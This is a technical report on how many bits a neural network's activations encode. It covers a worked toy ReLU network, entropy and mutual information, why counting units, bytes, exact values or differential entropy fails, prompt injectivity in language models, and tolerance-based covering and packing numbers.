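# Measuring How Much a Neural Network's Activations Encode: Real Numbers, Bits and Tolerances

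## Activations, bits and the question of size

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps, called layers, each made of simple arithmetic. The values computed along the way are the network's activations, and researchers who want to explain what a trained network does spend much of their time looking at them. One basic question is how many bits of information a set of activations carries. This is harder to answer than the size of a file, because it depends on which differences between activations count. This report covers how people have tried to decide which differences count, and what they found when they measured real networks.

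### A network small enough to work by hand

A layer takes a list of numbers. Each unit in the layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Training sets the multipliers in these sums, called weights, and they don't change afterwards. A common non-linear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit's output for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations, in order, form its activation vector.

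An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. The first hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂, the second x₂ − x₁, and the third 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, each followed by ReLU. The output adds the first two activations and gives the third a weight of zero. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the three sums are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.45. ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0, 0.45) and the output is 0.5. This calculation from input to output is called a forward pass.

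If the inputs can only be zeros and ones, there are four forward passes to do:

| Input | Activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ. The third unit does not contribute to the output. The hidden layer's representation is the map from the first column to the second over the stated inputs.

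The forward pass is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same activation vector, because nothing in the calculation is random. A chatbot can still answer the same question differently on different days. Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes much of the variation to a random draw that picks each token after the forward pass has finished. Some variation remains even with the draw switched off, because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's activations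 therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, although the forward pass repeats exactly when the batch is exactly the same.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three language models of 4 to 8 billion weights on the same texts at different batch sizes. In bfloat16, a compact number format that rounds coarsely, changing the batch size moved the activation vector at the end of the prompt by roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. In float16, which keeps three more binary digits of precision, the shift was about eight times smaller, as expected from 2³ = 8. In the 32-bit format, two of the three models gave vectors that matched to the last digit at least 99.9% of the time.

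Whether a 1% shift matters depends on what the vector is used for. Khatri trained simple classifiers on these activations, and only 0.076% of their classifications at the end of the prompt changed when the batch size or number format changed. The models' generated text changed more often. When the batch size changed in bfloat16, a quarter of the texts had a different token at the twentieth generated position. Still, this is rounding noise around a definite calculation, and theorists mostly ignore it and treat the network as an exact function.

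### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The bit as a measure of information goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. Three relays have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states and store three bits. In general, N distinguishable states need log₂ N bits, so a teletype with 32 symbols conveys 5 bits per symbol. The number of bits need not be whole; a wheel with ten positions holds about 3⅓ bits.

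By this rule, the four inputs in the table amount to 2 bits. The hidden layer maps each input to a different activation vector, so it also has four states, or 2 bits. The output has two states, or 1 bit.

Plain counting treats a rare state the same as a common one. Entropy corrects for that. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

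which is the average number of bits needed to say which value it took. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The first hidden unit above, if all four inputs are equally likely, is positive a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, and its entropy is about 0.81 bits. Entropy reaches log₂ N only when all N values are equally likely, and it falls to zero when the value is certain.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives, on average, about another:

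I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The third hidden unit makes a good example. An activation of 0 or 1 there identifies the input completely, while 0.5 leaves two candidates, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Half the time, then, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information between the input and this unit is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

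Because the network is deterministic, knowing the input leaves no uncertainty about a layer's activation vector. For a finite set of inputs, the mutual information between the input and the layer is therefore the entropy of that vector.

### Why anyone wants the number

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal values and computations, and they would like to know whether a layer discards part of its input. A layer cannot add information, because Shannon proved that when a finite deterministic machine transforms a stream of symbols, the output never has more entropy than the input. The two entropies are equal if a second machine could recover the original stream from the output. In the example, the hidden layer keeps both bits and the output drops one. *What do your logits know?* (2026) investigates how much of the information in a real language model's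 internal vectors survives into its logits, the scores it gives to each candidate for the next token. This matters to anyone who inspects a model only through its outputs, because they cannot see what the last step discards.

A second use is to find out how much information two parts of a network exchange. If two groups of units pass almost nothing between them, someone can study each on its own. Mutual information can be a badly misleading measure of exchange, because it can be high even when no signal passes between the parts. The third hidden unit has an activation of 0.5 exactly when the output is 1, so it shares a full bit with the output, the most it could. But its outgoing weight is zero, so it sends the output no signal. The two agree because both depend on the same inputs. To measure exchange, one has to change a unit's activation artificially and observe the effect downstream.

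Researchers also want to know whether one network represents the same data more compactly than another. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) compared 47 language models in this way, splitting the information in their representations into a share about the current token alone and a share about the tokens just before it. Models with a smaller share about the current token and a larger share about the preceding ones tended to perform better. This correlation doesn't establish that the difference in representation causes the difference in performance. Such comparisons also need to use the same rule for every network to decide which activations count as distinct, because otherwise the ranking may reflect differences in the rule.

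### Could hold, does hold, is used, is stored

"How much information is in this layer?" can mean at least four things, and they have different answers even for three hidden units.

Shannon noted that a teletype's 5 bits per symbol is a maximum, and that the actual rate depends on what people send. The small network's activations also have a maximum. If an observer records only whether each of the three hidden units is zero or positive, there are eight combinations, which can encode at most 3 bits. But the first two units can never both be positive, because they depend on x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and one is the negative of the other. Inputs can therefore produce only six patterns, which lowers the maximum to about 2.6 bits.

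How much the activations actually hold depends on the inputs. When the four binary inputs are equally likely, the observer sees four patterns and the activations hold 2 bits. When the same network receives only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally likely, they hold 1 bit. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of the internal vectors of Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, on 262,144 sentences from a large text collection. At each layer the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later in deeper layers. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed bandwidth of the layer. That may be right, but the paper measured only what the vectors held for those sentences under that estimator. Showing that the layer could not have held more takes a further argument.

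The later layers may use only part of the information in the activations. The small network's output is the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it uses 1 of the 2 bits available. One of the principles that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out for the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* is that information someone can decode from a representation may play no part in producing the behaviour. Researchers usually check that information is present with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property off the activation vector. To check that the information is used, they remove or alter it and see whether the output changes.

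The two tests often give different results. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, a distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to be closed next. Removing the directions in activation space that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the connection used to look up that bracket was blocked. The results can also depend on the layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), language models held conversations with partners of varying expertise. Probes could read the partner's level of expertise from early layers, but altering it had no effect on the output until past the middle of the network.

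Conversely, a poor probe score is weak evidence that a layer holds little information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects and found middle-layer activations from which probes recovered little about the count, although swapping those activations between images flipped the network's answer. A probe can miss information that later layers use, and the activations may also carry an intermediate signal that is not yet a count.

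How much the weights store is a separate question from how much the activations encode. The nine weights of the small network are the same in every row of the table, while the activations change from row to row. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) say that weights represent past data, the examples the network trained on, and activations represent new inputs. They measure the information in the weights by how much one can disturb them before performance suffers. They prove that this quantity constrains a suitably defined information in the activations, so the two are related but not interchangeable. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models of up to 20 million weights and found that they could memorize about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of binary digits per weight, from 16 to 32, raised the average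 only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures describe the capacity of the weights and don't measure how much the activation vector for one sentence encodes.

The ceiling of 3 bits on the activations came from considering only whether each unit was zero. Bits count discrete alternatives, but researchers treat activations as continuous. Without the restriction to zero or nonzero, 0.45 and 0.4500001 are different activations with infinitely many more between them, so there is no ceiling. Shannon faced the same problem with sound and other continuous signals. Specifying one exactly takes an infinite number of binary digits, so he required only accuracy within a certain tolerance.

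## Why counting numbers, bytes or exact values fails

A network's arithmetic doesn't determine which tolerance to use, so this section considers four obvious ways to measure size without one: the number of units in a layer, the number of bytes its activations take up in memory, the entropy of their exact values, and their differential entropy, which applies the entropy formula to continuous quantities. All four fail, some of them on networks with only a few units.

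### Counting units

A single real number can encode as much as all hundred outputs of a layer with a hundred units, because it has infinitely many digits and can carry the digits of the other numbers. For example, alternating the digits of 0.739 and 0.204 gives 0.723094, and anyone who knows the rule can read the first number off the odd positions and the second off the even ones. The same method works for a hundred numbers, and for endless decimals too, as long as we agree on whether to write 0.5 or 0.4999….

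When the inputs are whole numbers of limited length, a network can do something similar with ordinary weighted sums. Marron (2025) built such a network in *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design*. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. This one is "pseudo" because Marron set the weights by hand instead of training them. In the worked example, the inputs are the three-bit numbers 011, 010 and 011, or 3, 2 and 3. A single unit in the middle multiplies them by 1, 8 and 64 and adds the results, which gives 3 + 16 + 192 = 211. In binary that is 011010011, the three inputs written end to end, last one first.

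Recovering the three numbers from 211 relies on rounding. Numbers in the example have ten significant binary digits. Adding 4,096 to 211 should give 4,307, but at that size a ten-digit number can only be a multiple of 8, so the computer stores 4,304. Subtracting 4,096 again leaves 208, which is 211 with its last three binary digits set to zero. Adding and subtracting 32,768 sets the last six to zero and leaves 192. Subtraction and scaling then give the three numbers: 211 − 208 = 3, (208 − 192)/8 = 2, and 192/64 = 3.

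Marron means this as a provocation, not a practical design, and notes that the middle unit holds at least as many binary digits as the inputs did. The layer shrank from three units to one without losing anything. By the same method, a network that has to copy a long binary string could pass all of it through one unit. This does not show that training finds such solutions. They are fragile, because an error of 1 in the middle activation, less than half a percent, corrupts the first input.

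Function approximation theory has a similar trade between units and digits. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the smallest number of hidden units that can approximate every continuous function of d variables to any desired accuracy. For two or more variables, this number is d + 1, so a function of two variables needs three hidden units. One construction in the paper cuts the input space into small cells, rounds the function's value in each cell to a whole number, and stores these numbers as the digits of one very large integer. If the rounded values in five cells were 2, 7, 7, 4 and 0, the integer would contain the digits 27740. The first d units compute which cell the input is in, and the last unit extracts the matching digit. This requires a very unusual activation function (the fixed non-linear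 function that a unit applies to its sum), which is in effect a lookup table for the digits of every integer.

Greater accuracy requires more cells and therefore a longer integer. For functions with a bounded rate of change, the most bit-efficient of these networks needs a number of bits proportional to (1/ε)^d, where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of variables. With two variables, halving the error roughly quadruples the number of bits. In the tests, the integer reached about ten million bits while the number of units stayed fixed. No fixed-size network can avoid this growth, because it needs enough bits to distinguish all the functions that differ noticeably at that accuracy.

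The integer is a bias, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. It is a parameter, not an activation, so the result is no evidence that any activation carries ten million bits. The result does show that the number of units barely constrains how many bits it takes to describe the network's function, since the same three units can compute a function that takes a few dozen bits to describe or one that takes millions.

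Theorists of computation ran into the same difficulty with memory. Blum, Shub and Smale, in *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers*, described an idealised machine that treats each real number as a single object. The obvious way to measure its memory is to count the real numbers it stores. Michaux proved in 1989 that everything computable needs only a constant amount of memory by this measure, which makes the measure useless. Counting arithmetic on integers of any length as one step distorts time in a similar way. Under that rule, some machines can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

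Counting units can also greatly overestimate how much information the activations encode. If a thousand units each output 0 or 1 and always match, together they encode only one bit.

### Counting bytes

Actual computers keep a limited number of digits, so perhaps the thing to count is storage. Networks usually store activations as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, a few bits give the exponent, which fixes the number's rough size, and the rest give the significand, which holds its leading digits. For example, 0.45 is 1.8 × 2⁻², and the significand has to approximate the 1.8. Three formats are common:

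| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | 0.45 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 0.44999999 |
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.44995 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.44922 |

The two 16-bit formats split their bits differently. Float16 has finer steps but cannot go above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers about the same range as float32 with much coarser steps. The numbers 0.45 and 0.4500001 are different in float32 but round to the same value in either 16-bit format.

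Storage limits how much information activations can hold. A 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can hold at most 16 bits, and a layer of 4,096 such units can hold at most 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. But this limit depends on the number format. Converting bfloat16 activations to float32 appends sixteen zero bits to each one, which doubles the limit without changing what the activations encode.

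The information that matters downstream can also be far below the ceiling. Suppose a later unit reacts only to whether an activation is positive. If the activation is positive on 5 of 10 equally likely inputs, the later unit receives 1 bit. If it is positive on 9 of 10, the later unit receives

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

A byte count gives 16 or 32 bits in both cases, depending on the format.

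Large language models provide a practical example, because some of them use ReLU or its square and therefore output a great many exact zeros. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, wanted to save memory during training, when the computer has to keep activations for later use. They calculated how few bits per value would suffice if a fraction ρ of the values are zero and each value takes d bits in memory:

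h₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ)(d − 1).

Here h₂(ρ), the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability ρ, is the number of bits per value needed to record which values are zero. The second term is the number of bits per value needed to store the nonzero values, which need no sign bit because ReLU never outputs a negative number. For 16-bit values of which 90% are zero, the total is 0.469 + 0.1 × 15 ≈ 1.97 bits per value, about an eighth of the storage.

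The formula assumes that the values are independent and that the nonzero ones use every bit pattern equally often. Real activations are less evenly distributed, so the formula gives an upper bound on their entropy for a given share of zeros. In Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion weights, Zhu and colleagues found that about 93% of the values in the layers they examined were zero, which puts the bound near 1.5 bits per value. In a much smaller model, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%, so the bound fell from 8.5 to about 3.4 bits per value while the uncompressed byte count stayed the same. In practice, Zhu and colleagues' software compresses the activations of layers with many zeros and recovers every value exactly.

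Lossless compression is therefore a better guide than raw bytes, but it still preserves every digit of every nonzero value, including meaningless digits. In Khatri's experiments, changing only the batch size shifted bfloat16 activation vectors by around 1% of their length. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8% of their size, so the last stored digit or so of an activation may be rounding noise, which a lossless code keeps as if it were information about the text.

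However, ignoring the last digits isn't always safe. Marron's network uses rounding as a computing step and stores its first input in the last three binary digits of the middle activation. Which digits are noise depends on the network and can't be determined from the number format.

### Counting exact values

A more principled approach uses the mutual information between the input X and the layer's activation vector L. This measure doesn't depend on the format, and it reflects how often each input occurs. For a deterministic network it equals the entropy of L, as in the small network of the previous section. But if the activations are exact real numbers, the mutual information is nearly always either infinite or equal to the entropy of the input.

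If a network's inputs are continuous and a single unit's activation varies continuously with them, the activation's range can be divided into 2^k equally likely intervals. Knowing the activation means knowing which interval it falls in, which takes k bits to specify. Since k can be as large as we like, the activation holds more than any finite number of bits.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves a general version, in which the mutual information between the input and every layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. At least part of the input's distribution must have a well-behaved density, meaning that it spreads its probability smoothly over a region instead of piling it on single points. The activation function must either be smooth with a slope that is always positive, like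 the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid, or stretch and shrink distances only within fixed limits, like leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. "Almost every" excludes special cases such as setting all the weights to zero, which makes every activation constant.

Amjad and Geiger's proof uses how fast the entropy grows as the activations are rounded more finely. Rounding a d-dimensional vector to steps of 1/m gives an entropy of roughly d log₂ m bits, and the multiplier d is a kind of dimension. They show that in each layer this dimension is at least the width of the narrowest layer up to that point, counting the input. Every layer has at least one unit, so the dimension is at least 1 and the entropy grows without limit as the rounding gets finer. Even if a network compresses a thousand continuous inputs into one number, that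 number still carries infinitely many bits about them by this measure.

Ordinary ReLU escapes the theorem because it maps a whole range of inputs to exactly zero. Adapting an example from Amjad and Geiger, take a network with one input x and the output

ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6).

The output is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.2 at x = 0.6 and stays there. If half the inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 0.3 and half over the interval from 0.7 to 1, the output takes only two values and carries 1 bit. If both thresholds are raised by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.8, inputs between 0.7 and 0.8 fall on the slope. The output varies continuously there, so the mutual information increases from 1 bit to infinity. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proves that every ReLU network has infinitely many continuous input distributions for which the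 mutual information given the correct label is finite. But ReLU doesn't guarantee finite information. The third hidden unit in the previous section's small network outputs the average of the network's two inputs, so if those inputs vary continuously and independently, the hidden layer carries infinite information.

With a finite set of possible inputs, the answer is finite but hardly more useful. Two different inputs give the same weighted sum in a unit only if the weights satisfy one exact equation. The weights that satisfy it form a thin slice of all possible weights, like a plane in a room. A finite set of inputs has finitely many pairs, so there are finitely many slices, and random weights have zero probability of landing on any of them. A strictly increasing activation function gives different sums different activations, so the same argument applies at the next layer. Distinct inputs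 therefore have distinct activation vectors at every layer, and every layer has the same entropy as the input.

The small network's output kept only 1 of the 2 bits, but this exception depended on weights of exactly 1, 1 and 0. If they are changed to 1.001, 1 and 0.001, the four inputs give the outputs 0, 1.0005, 1.0015 and 0.001. All four differ, so the output now carries 2 bits, although for practical purposes the network still computes the same thing.

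*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) gives the general reason these counts fail. A deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, with essentially no loss, even when deeper layers have fewer units. The researchers' example is a network that classifies 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely inputs. As they measured the activations in ever smaller intervals, the information in every layer approached 12 bits at every stage of training.

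This finite case always applies when researchers work from a dataset. Geiger (2020) points out in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that most networks map the distinct examples in a dataset to distinct activation vectors, so the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of examples. For 60,000 different images, that is 15.9 bits in every layer, whether the network is fully trained or has random weights. Another 60,000 different images would raise it to 16.9 bits. Because the figure depends only on the number of distinct examples, it can't be used to compare layers or networks. Several groups nevertheless reported that layers lose information during training, and researchers disputed what those groups had measured.

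Kawaguchi and colleagues reasonably object to the infinite result because a digital computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so the mutual information is always finite on real hardware. If every input produces different activations, the mutual information equals the entropy of the inputs. Otherwise it is lower and depends on where the number format rounds. Switching from bfloat16 to float32 could change it without noticeably changing the network's behaviour.

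Even without these problems, exact mutual information would miss much of what researchers care about. It doesn't change when the activation vectors are relabeled, as long as different vectors stay different. Amjad and Geiger compare two networks that sort inputs into two classes. Both outputs carry infinite information about the input, and both determine the class completely. Checking whether the output exceeds 0.5 gives the class in one network but no information about it in the other, where the classes are interleaved along the output's range. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference in where the networks place their activations, because it doesn't depend on distance.

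### Language models and their prompts

Language models take prompts from a finite set, but it was not obvious that any of this applied to them, because they contain steps that merge different vectors. Normalisation, for example, rescales a vector to a standard size, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) can come out the same. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that the map from prompts to activations is almost always injective, meaning that different prompts produce different activations.

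The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues covers the decoder-only transformer, the standard design for models that write text, in which the activation vector at each token depends on that token and the ones before it. It compares the vectors at the last token of two different prompts. They treat the squared distance between these vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. They also show that any finite number of ordinary training steps has probability zero of moving the weights into that set.

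Exceptions are easy to construct. If two tokens have the same starting vector, swapping one for the other leaves every activation unchanged. Rounding and non-smooth activation functions can also cause collisions. The merging steps don't necessarily make tokens collide, because tokens produce only a limited collection of vectors, which may not include any two that a given step would merge. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes transformers given arbitrary input vectors, which are not invertible, from language models whose inputs have to be tokens, which are.

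Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web text and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle one and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models.

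The paper turns the theorem into a method for recovering a prompt from its activations. It works from left to right, using the tokens already recovered and trying candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed vector at that position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Anyone who stores these vectors is therefore in effect storing the user's text. However, the method needs the vectors at all positions in a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but the paper gives no efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

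By exact counting, then, the vector at the last token carries as many bits as the prompt, however long the prompt is. This can't be true of the numbers a computer stores. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. Its activation vectors have 4,096 components, which in a 16-bit format gives the ceiling of 65,536 bits worked out above. That is enough to distinguish all possible prompts of at most about 3,860 tokens. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so an enormous number of long prompts must share a last-token vector with other prompts. One reason a search through ordinary documents can find no such prompts is that most of them are random strings nobody will ever type, and meaningful text has far fewer bits per token.

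Exact injectivity also guarantees little about how robustly the activations separate two prompts. Rounding that shifts a vector of length 1 by 0.5% moves it by 0.005, which is five times the smallest first-layer gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their recovery method still works with noise if the error in each vector is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens. This guarantee depends on how far apart the vectors are compared with the noise, not only on whether they differ.

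### Differential entropy

For a continuous activation with probability density p, differential entropy replaces the sum in the entropy formula with an integral:

h = −∫ p(a) log₂ p(a) da.

Differential entropy is often finite where ordinary entropy is infinite, but it doesn't measure how much an activation encodes, because it can be zero or negative even when the activation varies continuously. If an activation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and w, its density is 1/w and its differential entropy is log₂ w bits. This is 1 bit for w = 2, 0 bits for w = 1 and −1 bit for w = ½.

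Doubling an activation adds exactly one bit to its differential entropy, the average of −log₂ p. The doubled variable has half the density over twice the range, so −log₂ p rises by 1 everywhere, and so does its average. Multiplying by any positive constant c adds log₂ c bits. In a layer of 4,096 units, doubling every activation adds 4,096 bits.

In many networks this change does not affect the output. Doubling the input of a leaky ReLU doubles its output, so if we double all the weights and biases leading into a layer of leaky ReLUs and halve all the weights leading out of it, the network still gives the same output for every input. The layer's differential entropy, however, grows by one bit per unit. It depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, just as the number for someone's height depends on whether it is measured in metres or centimetres.

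Differential entropy often has no finite value. A ReLU unit that outputs exactly zero for a good share of inputs has no density at zero, and by convention its differential entropy is then −∞. The same happens in any layer with more units than the network has inputs. The small network's three hidden activations depend on only two inputs, so the activation vectors lie on a folded surface in three-dimensional space. They have no density in that space because the surface has zero volume.

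Dividing each activation by its standard deviation would fix the units, but the result still wouldn't count distinguishable states. Suppose a unit's activations form two equally likely clusters, one spread evenly between 0 and 0.01 and the other between 1 and 1.01. The activation always identifies its cluster, which is worth at least 1 bit, yet the unit's differential entropy is log₂ 0.02 ≈ −5.6 bits. Narrower clusters would have even lower differential entropy, although they are easier to tell apart.

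Differential entropy does have a simple relation to ordinary entropy. Cut the range into bins of width Δ and record only which bin the activation falls in. For small bins, the entropy of that record is approximately

h − log₂ Δ.

In the two-cluster example, bins of width 0.01 give −5.6 + 6.6 = 1 bit, because each cluster fills one bin. Bins of width 0.001 give about 4.3 bits, because they also distinguish positions within each cluster. Geiger notes that enlarging the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activations, so the bin width matters only relative to the scale of the activations. Whether this unit holds 1 bit or 4.3 depends on whether a difference of 0.001 matters, which can't be determined from the density alone.

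## Definitions based on distance

One way to decide whether a difference of 0.001 matters is to set a tolerance ε and ignore differences up to that size. Measuring a layer's representational size this way also requires a set of inputs, which determines which activation vectors occur, and a distance, which is a rule for turning two activation vectors into a single number. The size is the base-2 logarithm of the number of vectors that remain distinct at tolerance ε.

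Allowing a tolerance fixes one of the failures of exact counting. When the output weights of the small two-input network changed slightly, its four outputs became 0, 1.0005, 1.0015 and 0.001, and the exact count rose from 1 bit to 2. With a tolerance of 0.01, the outputs 0 and 0.001 count as the same, and so do 1.0005 and 1.0015. That leaves two distinct outputs, so the size is 1 bit again. A tolerance of 0.1 or 0.5 gives the same answer. Distance-based definitions work best in cases like this, where activations form tight groups with wide gaps between them, because the choice of tolerance then hardly matters.

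The size depends on which inputs are on the list. Adding (0.7, 0.2) gives a fifth output of about 0.5, which raises the size at a tolerance of 0.01 to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The increase is the same whether that input is common or rare.

### Closeness is not transitive

Evenly spread activations are harder to count. Suppose a unit's activations on three inputs are 0, 0.9ε and 1.8ε, and activations count as the same if they are within ε of each other. Then 0 is the same as 0.9ε, and 0.9ε is the same as 1.8ε, but 0 and 1.8ε are different. Unlike equality, closeness is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't sort activations into groups. Without a further rule, "the number of distinct activations" has no definite value.

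One possible rule puts two vectors in the same group if a chain of vectors connects them, with each vector within ε of the next, and then counts the groups. Under this rule, the three activations form one group.

Binning divides the range of each activation into intervals, or bins, and counts the combinations of bins that occur. With bins of width 2ε, no value is more than ε from the middle of its bin. All three activations fall in the first bin if the bins start at 0, but if they start at −ε, the boundary at ε separates 1.8ε from the other two.

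The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain every activation vector. A ball is the set of all points within ε of some centre, and it need not be round. One ball centred on 0.9ε contains all three activations, so the covering number is 1.

The packing number P(ε) is the largest number of vectors one can choose with every pair more than ε apart. Here it is 2, because one can choose 0 and 1.8ε.

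The rules diverge further on a longer chain. For eleven activations spaced 0.9ε apart, from 0 to 9ε, they give:

| Rule | Count | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Merging chains | 1 | 0 |
| Covering | 4 | 2 |
| Binning, bins start at 0 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Binning, bins start at −ε | 6 | 2.58 |
| Packing | 6 | 2.58 |

Merging chains does worst here because it counts the two ends of the chain as the same, even though they are nine tolerances apart. Adding inputs can also lower the count. Activations of 0 and 1.8ε form two groups, but adding an input with activation 0.9ε joins them into one. If the inputs fill a connected region and the activations vary continuously with them, the activation vectors also form a connected set, so every layer has a size of 0 bits at every tolerance. The rule is reasonable only for finite sets of inputs whose activations form well-separated clusters.

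Binning is popular because it puts each activation in exactly one group and takes little computation. A computer only has to round the activations and count the distinct results. But two almost equal activations can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so the count depends on where the grid starts. This problem gets worse with more units, because the grid can split a tight cluster of vectors into as many as 2^d bins if the cluster sits where boundaries meet in all d units. With ten units, a cluster much narrower than the tolerance can count as 1,024 states, or 10 bits, and moving the grid by half a bin reduces the count to one state.

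### How covering and packing are related

Covering and packing don't need a grid, and each constrains the other:

P(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ P(ε).

The first inequality holds because two vectors more than 2ε apart can't both be within ε of the same centre. If they were, the path between them through the centre would be at most 2ε long. Each of the P(2ε) vectors therefore needs its own ball. The second inequality follows from choosing a largest possible set of vectors that are pairwise more than ε apart. Any other vector must be within ε of one of them, or it could be added to the set. Balls of radius ε around these P(ε) vectors therefore cover everything. In the chain of eleven, P(2ε) = 4, N(ε) = 4 and P(ε) = 6.

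The proof also suggests a practical method, which is to go through the activation vectors one at a time and keep each one that is more than ε from all those kept so far. The kept vectors are pairwise more than ε apart, and balls of radius ε around them cover the whole set, so their number lies between N(ε) and P(ε). This number still depends on the order of the vectors. With the three activations above, starting from 0.9ε keeps one vector, and starting from 0 keeps two.

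The gap between N(ε) and P(ε) can be large even for a tiny network. The maximum distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any one unit. The small network's hidden layer has the activation vectors (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0.5), (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) on its four binary inputs, and every pair is a maximum distance of 1 apart. At a tolerance of 0.5, the packing number is 4, or 2 bits. But all four vectors are 0.5 from the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so one ball covers them and the covering number is 1, or 0 bits.

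The network cannot produce that centre as an activation vector, because its first two hidden units are never both positive. If the centres had to be chosen from the four vectors, the covering number would be 4. Anyone reporting a covering number should therefore say where the centres may lie.

The packing number is the better count when an observer can tell two vectors apart only if they differ by more than ε. It is the size of the largest set of vectors that this observer would never confuse. The covering number is better when someone wants to record a stand-in for each vector with an error of at most ε. For the four vectors above, the stand-in (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is always accurate to within 0.5, but no one can tell from it which input the network received.

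### ε-entropy

The base-2 logarithm of the covering number is called the ε-entropy, or metric entropy. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) treated it systematically in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, and called the logarithm of the packing number the ε-capacity. Clements (1963), in *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions*, restates their definitions and credits them with the inequality between covering and packing numbers. He adds that one can rarely compute these numbers exactly, and that mathematicians usually find only how fast they grow as ε shrinks.

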